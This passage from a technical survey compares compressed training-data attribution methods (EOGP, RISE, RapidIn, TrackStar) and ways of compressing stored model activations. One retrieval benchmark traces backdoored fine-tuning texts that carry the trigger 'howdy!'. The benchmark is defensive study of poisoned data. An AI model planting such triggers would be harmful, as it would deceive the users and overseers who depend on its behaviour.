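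EOGP first rotates the gradient into EK-FAC's eigenvectors, keeps the m coordinates with the largest eigenvalues, and divides each by the square root of its eigenvalue plus λ. On OLMo 2, m is 262,144, or about 0.4% of the entries in an average weight matrix of the largest model. Because of EK-FAC's structure, the rotation can use two small matrices. EOGP also ranks each pair of input and error directions by its own eigenvalue, so, unlike LoGra's PCA option, it never discards a pair with a larger eigenvalue to keep one with a smaller eigenvalue.

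In the second stage, EOGP runs PCA on these m coordinates and keeps k components. Heo and colleagues fitted the PCA on 10,000 conversations, none of which they later scored. The m-by-m matrix of average products would have 69 billion entries, so they used the 10,000-by-10,000 table of inner products between conversations, which gives the same components. The number of conversations also limits k, since 10,000 vectors span at most 10,000 directions.

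The second stage accounts for correlations between coordinates, which EK-FAC ignores because it measures only each coordinate's average square. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and each has an average square of 1. EK-FAC gives them equal weight, and storing only one loses half the squared length. PCA instead picks their diagonal, along which all the variation lies, so a single number stores both. *Better Hessians Matter* found that, in the small networks it studied, the mismatch between EK-FAC's eigenvectors and those of the curvature it approximates grew with depth. Heo and colleagues prove that, within the space EK-FAC preselects, no other k directions reconstruct the half-whitened gradients with a smaller average error than PCA's, including EK-FAC's own top k. The preselection itself can still discard something useful.

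### One sign per coordinate

EOGP stores only the sign of each of the k numbers, plus one scale per weight matrix, which is the average absolute value of the numbers. The query keeps its full precision. For example, the vector (3, −1, 2, −2) has an average absolute value of 2, so EOGP stores the signs +, −, +, − and the scale 2, which stand for (2, −2, 2, −2). With the query (1, 0, 2, 1), the true inner product is 3 + 0 + 4 − 2 = 5, and the stored version gives 2 × (1 − 0 + 2 − 1) = 4.

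Storing only signs and a scale is less accurate when one coordinate is much larger than the rest. The vector (9, −1, 1, −1) has the same signs and a scale of 3, so the same query gets a score of 6 instead of 10. The stored vector loses 57% of the squared length, compared with 11% in the first example. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, the loss is about 36%.

In return, 2,048 coordinates take 258 bytes, including the scale, instead of 4,096 bytes at half precision. The same space holds nearly 16 times as many coordinates, and much of the rounding error cancels in an inner product over thousands of them. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) had already stored randomly projected gradients at one bit per number, which shrank an index for selecting fine-tuning data from 16.5 GB to 1.0 GB. Its scores did not use inverse curvature.

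Heo and colleagues tested which representations tolerate this rounding by comparing one-bit and 16-bit scores on GPT-2 with the same number of coordinates. The table shows the median correlation over 481 queries and the one-bit storage sizes.

| Method | 12 KB | 24 KB | 96 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGP | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| LoRIF | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.822 |
| LoGra, PCA | 0.750 | 0.570 | −0.355 |
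| LoGra, random | 0.604 | 0.447 | 0.086 |
| GraSS | 0.330 | 0.079 | −0.205 |

They suggest that half-whitening evens out the sizes of the coordinates, which sign storage requires, but they did not test this separately. The order of operations may matter too. EOGP applies the curvature before rounding, while LoGra applies its inverse curvature after rounding, so the inverse also magnifies rounding errors in flat directions.

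### Returning to a random map for long sketches

PCA needs a dense m-by-k matrix for each weight matrix. At k = 2,048, each PCA matrix takes 1.07 GB, for a total of 481 GB across the 448 weight matrices of the largest OLMo 2 model. At k = 32,768, the total would be about 7.7 TB, and PCA on 10,000 conversations could not produce that many components.

For long sketches, Heo and colleagues offer a variant called EOGP-R. It keeps the EK-FAC stage but replaces PCA with a randomised Hadamard transform, the simplest form of the fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform. The program can regenerate this transform from a seed, so it doesn't need to store or fit a large matrix. The Hadamard transform takes about 4.7 million additions and subtractions per weight matrix at any k, whereas the PCA step takes 537 million multiplications at k = 2,048.

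A random map is safer here than on raw gradients because half-whitening has already applied the curvature. The score is therefore a plain inner product, with no inverted matrix for the projection to distort. Heo and colleagues rely on a guarantee from Joel Tropp's *Improved analysis of the subsampled randomized Hadamard transform* (2010). If k is large enough, then with high probability the transform approximately preserves all lengths, and therefore inner products, within a fixed low-dimensional subspace. The transform also spreads weight evenly, which should suit sign storage. PCA makes better use of a small k because it puts the most important directions first, but this advantage shrinks once k is large enough to include most of the directions that matter.

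### Retraining results on GPT-2

Heo and colleagues compared EOGP with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF on GPT-2, giving each method between 12 and 1,536 KB of storage per example. The baselines stored 16-bit numbers. At 96 KB, EOGP had a higher LDS than any baseline at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, it came close to K-FAC with full 162 MB gradients. Uncompressed EK-FAC had the highest LDS. In the removal test, deleting the passages that EOGP ranked highest raised perplexity more than deleting those the baselines ranked highest.

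One-bit storage accounts for only part of this lead. When every method used 16-bit numbers, EOGP was still ahead at the larger budgets. The baselines also remained behind EOGP when they used one-bit storage. The LDS of one-bit LoGra and GraSS fell as their budgets grew, and that of one-bit LoRIF improved only slowly.

However, the small training set may favour learned directions. WikiText-2 yields 4,656 training passages, so their gradients span at most 4,656 directions in each of GPT-2's 48 linear layers. Storing one sign per direction would take about 28 KB per example. With 96 KB per example, a PCA fitted on the training set could in principle keep every direction in which the preselected gradients vary, and the only further loss would come from reducing each coordinate to its sign. With a corpus of millions of examples, PCA has to leave out most directions.

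### OLMo 2 and the cost of learning directions

Heo and colleagues evaluated EOGP on four fine-tuned OLMo 2 models by comparing its rankings with those from full-gradient EK-FAC, instead of retraining the models. At equal storage, EOGP agreed with EK-FAC more closely than the baselines did on all four models, especially at small budgets. With less than 16 KB per example, it was competitive with baselines that used over 100 times as much storage.

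The table shows what it takes to store 2,048 signs per weight matrix. The times are for one B200 GPU. LoGra stored 2,025 16-bit numbers per weight matrix.

| Model | Full gradient | EOGP sketch | PCA fitting, once | EOGP, per example | LoGra, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.1 GB | 28.9 KB | 4.5 min | 0.056 s | 0.058 s |
| 7B | 13.0 GB | 57.8 KB | 8.9 min | 0.100 s | 0.132 s |
| 13B | 25.4 GB | 72.2 KB | 11.1 min | 0.147 s | 0.166 s |
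| 32B | 62.4 GB | 115.6 KB | 18.4 min | 0.247 s | 0.278 s |

At these speeds, indexing a million examples for the 32B model would take about 69 hours on one GPU. The times don't include fitting EK-FAC. EOGP also needs about 2.3 TB of temporary disk space to cache the 10,000 fitting conversations, because before the PCA step each example has 262,144 coordinates per weight matrix, or 235 MB in total.

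The storage comparisons leave out the 481 GB of PCA matrices because all examples share them. For the 32B model, the matrices take up more space than the sketches until the index reaches about 4.2 million examples. At 100 million examples, they add about 4%. An analyst with a smaller dataset can reduce k to 256, which cuts the matrices to 60 GB and the sketches to 15 KB each. A million examples would then take about 75 GB in all, still far less than a baseline with 100 times the sketch size. With 10,000 examples, the matrices alone would take up 6 MB per example, and the saving over such a baseline would disappear.

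The matrices also slow down queries. Heo and colleagues needed 60 seconds to process 100 queries against 1,000 stored examples on the 32B model. Most of this time was probably spent loading the matrices, since scoring takes little arithmetic. If so, a single query would take nearly as long as 100, and processing queries in batches would save time.

Ablations on the 7B model support both the PCA step and storing only signs. At equal storage, PCA agreed with EK-FAC more closely than keeping EK-FAC's own top directions did. One-bit storage beat 16-bit storage because it left room for more coordinates. With the same number of coordinates, the two precisions agreed with EK-FAC about equally well.

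### Agreement with EK-FAC as a measure of accuracy

The OLMo 2 results all depend on EK-FAC rankings being a good substitute for retraining. The evidence for this is that agreement with EK-FAC rankings correlates closely with LDS on GPT-2 across 28 configurations. Of these, 25 were five compression methods at five storage budgets, the largest 128 times the smallest, and the other three were uncompressed EK-FAC, K-FAC and gradient inner products. More storage tends to improve both agreement and LDS, so part of the correlation may only reflect the difference between small and large sketches. EK-FAC also agrees perfectly with itself by definition. Choosing between methods requires knowing the correlation at a fixed budget, which would rest on only five compressed configurations.

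EK-FAC's own errors matter most when a compressed method comes close to it. *Better Hessians Matter* measured how much LDS drops with each approximation between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. In an eight-layer network trained for 100 epochs on small images of digits, the steps up to and including EK-FAC accounted for about 76% of the total drop. The step that replaces each layer's curvature matrix with EK-FAC's version accounted for roughly 30% of the total. LoGra estimates the curvature of its sketches directly, so comparing it with EK-FAC could penalise it for avoiding that drop.

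EOGP uses EK-FAC both to weight the gradients and to preselect directions, so measuring agreement with EK-FAC could favour it. To check this, Heo and colleagues applied EK-FAC half-whitening to gradients before LoGra and GraSS compressed them. On the 7B model, EOGP still agreed with EK-FAC much more closely than either method did. The half-whitened versions generally did worse than the originals. Weighting gradients with EK-FAC is therefore not enough to produce close agreement with it.

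EOGP also preselects EK-FAC's highest-eigenvalue directions, and the control did not give the baselines this second link to EK-FAC. Preselecting these directions is sensible if EK-FAC is right, but it helps EOGP reproduce EK-FAC's rankings even if they are wrong. The GPT-2 retraining results are better evidence that EOGP captures real influence, because they don't depend on EK-FAC being correct. A tail-patch test on OLMo 2, like Li and colleagues' tests on Olmo 3, wouldn't depend on it either, but Heo and colleagues did not run one.

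The candidate pool was also small, at 1,000 conversations. The top 20 made up 2% of it, but would make up only 0.002% of an index of a million. A larger pool contains more unrelated examples that compression error could lift into the top 20, and TRAK's retrieval of facts had collapsed when Chang and colleagues enlarged the pool. Testing EOGP on a larger pool would require computing many more full gradients, although a program could score each one and then discard it.

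## Count sketches of final-layer activations with RISE

The gradient methods described so far run a model forwards on each text and then backwards to compute its gradient. The output layer's gradient doesn't require the backward pass, because the forward pass already produces both of its parts. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISE (Readout Influence Sketching Estimator), which uses this fact to build attribution from final-layer activations.

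### The gradient at the output layer

A language model's last step multiplies the final activation h by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Subtracting 1 from the probability of the correct token gives the prediction error r. As in any linear layer, the gradient for one token is an outer product, here exactly rhᵀ, so the inner product of two such gradients is

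(r·r′)(h·h′),

an error similarity times an activation similarity.

Suppose the vocabulary is Paris, London and Rome. The query's correct token is Paris, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so r is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). The first of two training examples also has Paris as its correct token, and its error is (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3). The second has London as its correct token, and its error is (0.5, −0.8, 0.3). Their error similarities with the query are 0.72 and −0.71. If both have an activation similarity of 10 with the query, their scores are 7.2 and −7.1. Activations alone would rank them equally, although training on the second makes Paris less likely.

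To compare two whole texts, a program sums the outer products over each text's tokens and takes the inner product of the two sums. *Efficient Forward-Only Data Valuation for Pretrained LLMs and VLMs* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already used this score, without sketching, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. In one test with ten task types on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 98.9% of the top-ranked training examples had the same task type as the query. Comparing embeddings without the prediction error gave 14.8%.

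### Matching errors by token and by meaning

The error similarity r·r′ treats every token as unrelated to every other. If the correct token is "cat" in one text and "kitten" in another, the two errors have little in common. RISE therefore adds a second channel, which maps each error into the space of token embeddings:

g = Wᵀr.

This is the average embedding of the tokens the model predicted, minus the embedding of the correct one. The similarity g·g′ compares every token in one error with every token in the other, weighting each pair by how similar their embeddings are, so "cat" and "kitten" can now match.

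Ran and colleagues call the two channels RH, for rhᵀ, and GH, for ghᵀ. GH equals the gradient of an imaginary matrix, set to the identity, between the final activation and W, so it is not part of the output layer's gradient. RISE adds the two channels' scores with weights of 0.7 for RH and 1.0 for GH.

Ran and colleagues illustrated the difference by using a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to rank seven short texts for the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket".

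| Candidate | Relation to the query | RH rank | GH rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat sleeps on blanket | same meaning and words | 1 | 2 |
| Kitten napping on throw | same meaning | 2 | 1 |
| Tabby dozed on quilt | same meaning | 3 | 3 |
| Sleepy cat, blanket ad | same words | 4 | 5 |
| Cat food, blanket orders | same words | 5 | 6 |
| Feline dozing on coverlet | same meaning | 6 | 4 |
| Stock market crashed | none | 7 | 7 |

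GH moves the "feline" paraphrase above the two texts that only share words with the query. RH already ranks the other two paraphrases correctly, probably because the activation similarity used in both channels also reflects meaning.

### Truncation and hashing

The output-layer gradient of Pythia-1B has 103 million entries, and storing it for 5,000 texts would take 959 GB at half precision. RISE shortens it before forming any outer product. For each token of a text, it does the following:

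1. Keep the model's most likely tokens and the correct one, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Compute r and g from these tokens alone.
3. Count-sketch r, g and h separately, and scale each sketch to length 1.
4. Multiply the sketch of r by the sketch of h, do the same for g and h, and add the products to the text's running totals.

The 128 likely tokens and the correct one that are kept make up about 0.24% of the vocabulary and hold 85.6% of the probability, but they account for 99.6% of the error's squared length. The other tokens contribute little because squaring makes small probabilities much smaller. If 14% of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, the squares add up to about 0.0000004. The shortened g also points in almost the same direction as the full one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993. The retrieval experiments used an adaptive version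 of this rule, which keeps likely tokens until they hold 92% of the probability among at most 256 candidates.

With 128 buckets each for r and g and 24 for h, RISE stores 6,144 numbers per text. Like LoGra, it projects both sides of the gradient, but with count sketches instead of dense matrices, and it has the same weakness. If two tokens have the same error but unrelated activations, the paper's variance bound allows a typical sketching error in the RH score of about 20% of the product of the gradients' lengths. A dense projection to 3,072 numbers, the size of the RH sketch, would have a typical error of 1.8%. Some of RISE's sketching error cancels when it adds up many tokens.

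Ran and colleagues estimate that RISE has 10 to 15 times less sketching variance than a random projection of the full gradient with the same number of dimensions. Most of that reduction comes from sketching a shorter vector, since they estimate that the output layer accounts for about 30% of the gradient's squared length. The true inner products shrink too, so the error is no smaller relative to the vectors' lengths.

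### Why a fixed hash suits unknown queries

A count sketch's buckets and signs depend only on a random seed, so an analyst can add texts to the index or sketch new queries at any time with the same hash. With PCA, as in EOGP, new data may require new directions, and the analyst then has to project every stored text again.

The hash also treats rare and common tokens the same, while PCA tends to drop the rare ones. In RISE, a rare trigger word has its own coordinate in r, and step 1 always keeps that coordinate at positions where the word is the correct token. Truncation makes hashing fast, because the program only has to add up the retained tokens.

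### RapidIn

RISE's main competitor on storage is RapidIn, introduced in *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2024). RapidIn sketches the gradient of the whole model. It first scales each layer's gradient to length 1, as Yazdanfar explains in an article with the same title. It then shuffles the entries, gives each a random sign, and adds them up in groups. This resembles a count sketch with equal-sized buckets. A full random permutation of 7 billion entries would be slow to store and apply, so RapidIn arranges the gradient as a table and repeatedly permutes its rows and columns.

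Lin and colleagues report that RapidIn achieves compression of more than 200,000 times and a speedup of more than 6,326 times. Its score is an inner product of sketches and does not use inverse curvature. RapidIn still has to compute the full gradient of every text, and it ran out of memory on the 32-billion-parameter model in Ran and colleagues' tests.

### Three retrieval tasks

Ran and colleagues tested RISE on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 to 32 billion. Each task had 5,000 candidate texts and 100 queries:

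- In the backdoor task, 438 candidates contain the trigger "howdy!", and the queries are outputs that contain it too.
- In the finance–medical task, 500 medical texts are mixed with financial ones, and the queries are medical.
- In the Brain Rot task, 500 well-written texts are mixed with junk such as fragments and strings of web addresses, and the queries are well written.

They ran each task on two models, the original pretrained model and one fine-tuned on the candidates. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (auPRC), which is 1 when every correct text ranks above every incorrect one. They computed it from only the top and bottom K texts in each ranking, so correct texts in the middle do not lower the score. The table averages over four values of K and both models. BM25 and the general-purpose text embedding E5 don't use the model under study.

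| Method | Backdoor | Finance–medical | Brain Rot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, Pythia-14M | 0.691 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| RISE, Pythia-6.9B | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.830 |
| TrackStar, Pythia-6.9B | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.476 |
| RapidIn, Pythia-6.9B | 0.475 | 0.881 | 0.854 |
| RISE, OLMo-3-32B | 0.999 | 0.906 | 0.842 |
| TrackStar, OLMo-3-32B | 0.735 | 0.955 | 0.706 |
| BM25 | 0.270 | 0.921 | 0.518 |
| E5 embeddings | 0.349 | 0.968 | 0.590 |

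RISE has the best overall average on every model, and the backdoor task accounts for much of its lead. On the finance–medical task, E5 does better than any attribution method in the table, so the task mostly tests whether a method can recognise a topic.

The backdoor task has an even simpler solution, since searching for the string "howdy!" would find every correct text. RISE also did almost equally well before and after fine-tuning, scoring 0.996 and 0.999 on Pythia-6.9B. The pretrained model has not seen the fine-tuning texts, so its scores can be used to predict the effect of training on them but not to measure what the model learned from them. Since RISE scored nearly perfectly without that information, the task doesn't require it. RapidIn scored about 0.10 before fine-tuning and 0.85 after.

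An ablation on the finance–medical task compared the channels. On the pretrained Pythia-1B, the auPRC at K = 100 was 0.777 for RH, 0.880 for GH and 0.872 for both. On the 32B model, the values were 0.816, 0.832 and 0.839. GH alone performed better than RH alone and about as well as both together, although it isn't part of the output layer's gradient.

### Storage and sketch size

The next table gives index sizes and accuracy on the backdoor task with pretrained models. It lists the buckets for r, h and g in that order.

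| Model and method | Buckets | Index | Build time | auPRC, K = 5 | auPRC, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, RISE | 128, 24, 128 | 60.8 MB | 44 s | 0.996 | 0.939 |
| Pythia-1B, RISE | 64, 12, 64 | 16.9 MB | 42 s | 0.965 | 0.865 |
| Pythia-1B, TrackStar | – | 163 MB | 116 s | 0.653 | 0.814 |
| Pythia-1B, RapidIn | – | 1.6 GB | 27 min | 0.190 | 0.115 |
| OLMo-3-32B, RISE | 16, 8, 28 | 6.2 MB | 4.3 min | 0.962 | 0.864 |
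| OLMo-3-32B, RISE | 24, 8, 35 | 7.4 MB | 5.0 min | 0.988 | 0.900 |
| OLMo-3-32B, RISE | 48, 64, 16 | 41.9 MB | 4.6 min | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| OLMo-3-32B, TrackStar | – | 1.1 GB | 11 min | 0.379 | 0.783 |

Ran and colleagues report that RISE's index is 28 to 112 times smaller than RapidIn's. The ratio depends on the settings, since RapidIn stored 65,536 numbers per text and RISE stored 6,144 or 1,536. The table also understates RapidIn's accuracy in ordinary attribution. After fine-tuning, RapidIn's auPRC on Pythia-1B was 0.820 at K = 5 and 0.759 at K = 50.

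Halving all three sketches on Pythia-1B reduced accuracy slightly at the top of the ranking and more further down. On the 32B model, the largest sketch has fewer buckets for g than the other two but many more for h, and it was the most accurate at K = 50. This fits the variance bound, in which having few activation buckets causes the largest errors.

The smallest sketch from the 32B model, with 352 numbers per text, did poorly when the researchers added a million web texts to the backdoor task. In the top ten, 5.9% of its results were correct, against 3.0% for BM25. In the top 100, BM25 was ahead by 5.2% to 3.4%. The researchers did not report results for a larger sketch on this pool.

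They also adapted Chang and colleagues' fact-tracing benchmark to Pythia-1B. With a million candidates, RISE had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.235 and TrackStar had 0.013. Chang and colleagues' own version of TrackStar had reached 0.365 with a larger model and a much larger pool, so the version compared with RISE may have been much weaker.

### Choosing data for continued pretraining

In another test, OLMo-3-32B ranked 50,000 texts, of which 5,000 were well written and the rest junk. Of the 5,000 texts RISE ranked highest, 87.6% were well written, compared with 65.1% for TrackStar, 63.8% for BM25 and 10.3% for a random choice. Ran and colleagues then trained Pythia-1B for 20 epochs on each method's 5,000 texts.

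Perplexity on well-written texts fell from 36.7 to 2.3 with RISE's selection and to 6.6 with TrackStar's. A perplexity of 2.3 is very low for ordinary prose, so these texts may be unusually repetitive or similar to the training texts. Accuracy on a long-context word-counting test rose from 2.1% to 4.1%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, RISE's selection left accuracy almost unchanged at 26.6%, while the random selection gave the highest score, 28.3%. The experiment is good evidence that RISE can separate clean text from junk, but weaker evidence that the selected data makes a better model. It doesn't test attribution, because the model that ranked the texts was not the one trained on them.

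### What high gradient energy means

Ran and colleagues chose the output layer because its gradient is large. They call the gradient's squared length its energy, and in their largest model the output layer had up to 27.8 times the energy of the average transformer layer. This ratio grows with depth partly because a deeper model divides the remaining energy among more layers. If the output layer always held 30% of the total, the ratio would be about 5 in a model with 12 transformer layers and 27 in one with 64, though 70% of the energy would lie outside the output layer in both.

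Energy is also a poor guide to influence when the score includes inverse curvature, which gives steep directions less weight. At λ = 0.01, a direction with an average squared gradient of 1 adds 0.99 to the effective dimension, and one with an average squared gradient of 0.1 adds 0.91. The first direction has ten times the energy of the second but contributes less than 10% more to the influence.

RISE discards most of the information about energy when it scales every token's sketches to length 1. The error vector for a token the model predicted with 99% probability is about 100 times shorter than for one it predicted with 1% probability, but RISE counts both tokens equally. The paper acknowledges that this scaling biases the estimate.

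Training on a text also changes the layers below W, which alters the query's final activation. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem in their derivation by assuming that each input's activation can move independently, so that only W carries influence from one text to another. But in a real transformer, all texts share the lower layers. Ran and colleagues list omitting these layers as a structural bias that a larger sketch cannot remove. Earlier researchers also disagreed about whether late layers are reliable. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue that opposing gradients cancel in late layers and inflate the scores, while Vitel and Chhabra prove that including weights with high cancellation can improve the scores.

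The main evidence for dropping curvature is an ablation of TrackStar with Pythia-1B. The TrackStar version in the tables above used neither unit normalization nor the curvature correction, though both had helped in Chang and colleagues' fact-tracing tests. At a projection dimension of 16, adding the curvature correction raised the Brain Rot score at K = 5 from 0.527 to 0.609 but cut the backdoor score from 0.652 to 0.260. At a dimension of 32, it lowered the backdoor score only from 0.672 to 0.565, so much of the harm may come from estimating curvature with a very short sketch. With Pythia-160M, EK-FAC with full gradients scored 0.816 on Brain Rot at K = 10, close to RISE's 0.849.

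Retrieval success also did not track closeness to the gradient. On Pythia-14M, with 500 backdoor candidates, exact cosine similarity between output-layer gradients had an auPRC of 0.844 at K = 5. Truncating the errors raised it to 0.932, count-sketching the truncated errors lowered it to 0.738, and full RISE, with both channels, reached 0.969. RISE did better than the exact gradient, so its success must come from something other than approximating the gradient accurately.

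*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) introduces a harder benchmark that removes the shortcuts in these tasks. It is built from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, with paraphrased queries and decoy documents on the same topics. It tests whether a method finds the document that supports an answer, but it still doesn't test whether that document influenced the model's output.

### The retraining test

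Ran and colleagues report an LDS in an appendix. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 128 random halves of a 2,000-text Brain Rot pool, with three seeds per half, for a total of 384 training runs.

| Method | LDS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.204 | 0.188 to 0.222 |
| TrackStar, full model | 0.178 | 0.161 to 0.195 |
| Cosine similarity of final activations | 0.146 | 0.132 to 0.161 |
| TrackStar, output layer only | 0.053 | 0.035 to 0.072 |
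| Random scores | 0.011 | −0.008 to 0.029 |

RISE's lead over full-model TrackStar is much smaller here than in the Brain Rot retrieval task, and their intervals overlap slightly. Restricting TrackStar to the output layer, the most direct test of the premise that influence concentrates there, removed more than two thirds of its LDS. Simply comparing final activations did far better, so RISE's accuracy probably comes more from the activations, the GH channel and the scaling than from the output layer's high energy.

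The dataset may also favour methods that recognise types of text. Some random halves contain more well-written texts than others, and a score that only separated well-written text from junk would predict part of the difference between the resulting models. In the LoRIF tests on WikiText-103, which contains only encyclopedia text, final-layer similarity had an LDS barely above zero, compared with 0.146 here. Ran and colleagues report no LDS for RISE on such a uniform dataset.

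## Searching and comparing stored activations

RISE combines activations with prediction errors, but many analyses need only the activations. An analyst might look for all the tokens that a model represents in a similar way, or compare the representations of two models. An activation of 4,096 numbers takes 8 KB at half precision, so storing one for each of a billion tokens takes about 8 TB per layer. Compressing each activation to 256 bits would reduce this to 32 GB.

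### Random-hyperplane hashing

In 2002, Moses Charikar introduced a simple way to produce such bits. The program draws 256 random Gaussian vectors, takes the inner product of each with the activation, and stores only the signs. Each vector defines a plane through the origin, and the sign records which side of the plane the activation lies on. A random plane separates two activations with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between them, so the share of bits that differ estimates the angle. If 64 of the 256 bits differ, the estimate is 45°.

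When two activations are at a right angle, each bit differs with probability ½, so with 256 bits the share that differ has a standard error of √(¼/256) = 1/32, or 5.6° as an angle. At 20° the standard error is 3.5°. Using 1,024 bits halves both errors.

Such errors matter more in a large search than in a single comparison. Suppose a billion stored activations are all at right angles to the query. By chance, about 50 will appear to be within 60° of the query, and nearly 200,000 within 70°. A true match at 70° would be lost among them. Search systems therefore often use the bits only to choose candidates, then rank them with more precise vectors.

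### Subtracting the common component

Activations from the same layer often share a large common component, which carries no information about how one token differs from another. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector m of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 that is perpendicular to m. The individual parts are 90° apart in an unrelated pair and 60° apart in a related pair. The table shows how well a 256-bit hash distinguishes the two pairs.

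| | With m | After subtracting m |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between unrelated activations | 8.1° | 90° |
| Angle between related activations | 5.7° | 60° |
| Difference | 2.4° | 30° |
| Standard error of each angle | about 2° | about 5.5° |

With m included, the difference is barely larger than the error. Subtracting the average activation before hashing (centring) makes the difference more than five times the error.

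A dense random projection has the same problem, because its error grows with the total length of the vectors. With 256 dimensions, the typical error in the inner product of two of these activations is about 9, while the individual parts contribute only between −1 and 1. Most of this error is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change a query's ranking. The part that varies between candidates is typically 10/√256, or 0.63, compared with 0.06 after centring. The analyst can still subtract Pm later if the stored sketches come from a linear projection, but not if they are sign bits, which don't record sizes.

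Tests on text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to represent whole texts, show that centring doesn't always help. *CoRECT* (Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues, 2025) reduced each coordinate to one bit by comparing it with either zero or its median. Using the median roughly centres the data. The paper measured how many of the relevant passages appeared in the top 100 results from a search of 100 million passages.

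| Embedding model | Uncompressed | Bits from zero | Bits from median |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 50.9% | 19.2% | 39.5% |
| Jina V3 | 44.2% | 41.4% | 35.7% |
| Snowflake V2 | 53.4% | 49.4% | 43.4% |
| Snowflake V1 | 50.9% | 32.5% | 18.0% |

Recall doubled for E5 with the median but fell for the other three. Caspari and colleagues suspect that estimating the medians from limited samples caused some of the drop, but they don't identify the main cause. An analyst should therefore compute one average from a large sample, use it for every activation, and check that it improves the search.

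### How much compression costs in practice

In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) compressed text embeddings by keeping fewer coordinates and storing each with fewer bits. In one version they applied PCA and then a random rotation. The rotation spreads the variance evenly over the coordinates without discarding anything, so rounding harms them all about equally. Without the rotation, keeping more PCA components sometimes made the results worse.

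The table shows this version's results for gte-Qwen2, whose embeddings have 3,584 numbers at four bytes each. Scores are percentages of the uncompressed score, for the best combination of dimensions and bits within each limit.

| Storage limit | Classification | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (11 bits) | 99.5 | 77.6 | 49.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% (115 bits) | 100.0 | 98.1 | 86.6 | 52.1 |
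| 1% (1,147 bits) | 100.0 | 100.1 | 100.4 | 95.3 |
| 10% (11,469 bits) | 100.0 | 100.2 | 100.5 | 98.9 |

Classification needs only one byte per text, probably because tasks such as telling good reviews from bad ones depend on very few directions. Kisako and colleagues also fitted PCA separately for each dataset, which makes the first components more likely to include those directions. Retrieval has to distinguish each text from thousands of similar ones. A 256-bit sketch falls between the second and third rows, where the retrieval score rises from 52.1 to 95.3.

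Caspari and colleagues did not test a plain random projection, but they did test locality-sensitive hashing, the family that includes random hyperplanes. It did relatively well at moderate compression but much worse at one bit per original 32-bit number. At the same compressed size, storing numbers less precisely usually preserved recall better than dropping coordinates. No method was best for all four models.

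These results may not carry over to a language model's internal activations. Developers train embedding models to place similar texts close together, whereas internal activations only have to be useful to later layers. *DReSD* (Gritta, Xue and Lampouras, 2025) provides some evidence from real activations. To speed up Llama 2 models, it searches 19 to 57 million stored final-layer activations for the one closest to the current activation, then proposes the tokens that followed it, several at once, for the model to check.

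Gritta and colleagues standardise each of an activation's 4,096 or 5,120 coordinates, reduce them to 64 with PCA, and scale the result to length 1. The 64 components hold only 30–40% of the variance, yet the search had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.936, compared with 0.942 for 128 components. The model also accepted nearly the same share of the proposed tokens. Accuracy fell sharply without the two normalisation steps, which include centring. The final layer's activations directly determine the next token, so this test is weak evidence about earlier layers or about features that have no immediate effect on the output.

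### Probes, features and similarity measures

None of these experiments measured how compression affects interpretability tools, but the error formulas can be used to roughly estimate the effect. A probe is a linear classifier trained on activations, and its score is the inner product of an activation with a fixed direction. If both vectors have length 1, a random projection to 256 dimensions typically changes this score by 0.06. That error is small if the two classes have average scores of 0.1 and 0.5, but too large if the averages are 0.10 and 0.12. An analyst who knows the direction before storing the activations can avoid this error by storing the score itself, which takes two bytes.

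Sparse autoencoders are harder to apply to a sketch. They represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. With 16,384 directions to check, the largest error will be about four times the typical error, or 0.25, so a feature that is absent from the activation could look strongly active.

Similarity measures such as linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compare two models using the inner products between each model's activations on the same texts. Averaging over many texts doesn't remove the sketching error, because CKA squares the inner products and the squared errors are always positive. If the activations are spread evenly over 64 directions and the analyst sketches each model to 256 dimensions with its own random matrix, two identical models would have a CKA of about 0.8 instead of 1. Using the same matrix for both would fix this case, but it requires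 layers of equal width.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. The vector must be full-length, but it takes only 8 KB, so there is little reason to compress it.

### Attribution to a chosen direction

In papers on attribution from activations, "projection" usually means the inner product with one chosen direction. This gives a single number per example, whereas a random projection keeps some information about every direction. The chosen direction may come from a probe or from the average difference between activations with and without a trait, such as malice.

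Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put such a direction, v, into the influence formula. An ordinary query gradient depends on the exact wording of one output. They replace it with the gradient of vᵀa, where a is the model's activation on a test prompt:

score = cᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g, where c is the gradient of vᵀa with respect to the parameters.

The score estimates how a training example changed the strength of the concept. It takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence score, so Kowal and colleagues derive two faster versions. They substitute the identity for the inverse curvature matrix and for a matrix that describes how a parameter change from the training example affects activations on the test prompt. This leaves only the inner product of v with the loss gradient at that layer. They approximate it by the **projection difference**, which subtracts the activation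 of the model's own answer from that of the training answer to the same prompt, then takes the inner product of the result with v. The **vector filter** takes the inner product of v with the training answer's activation alone.

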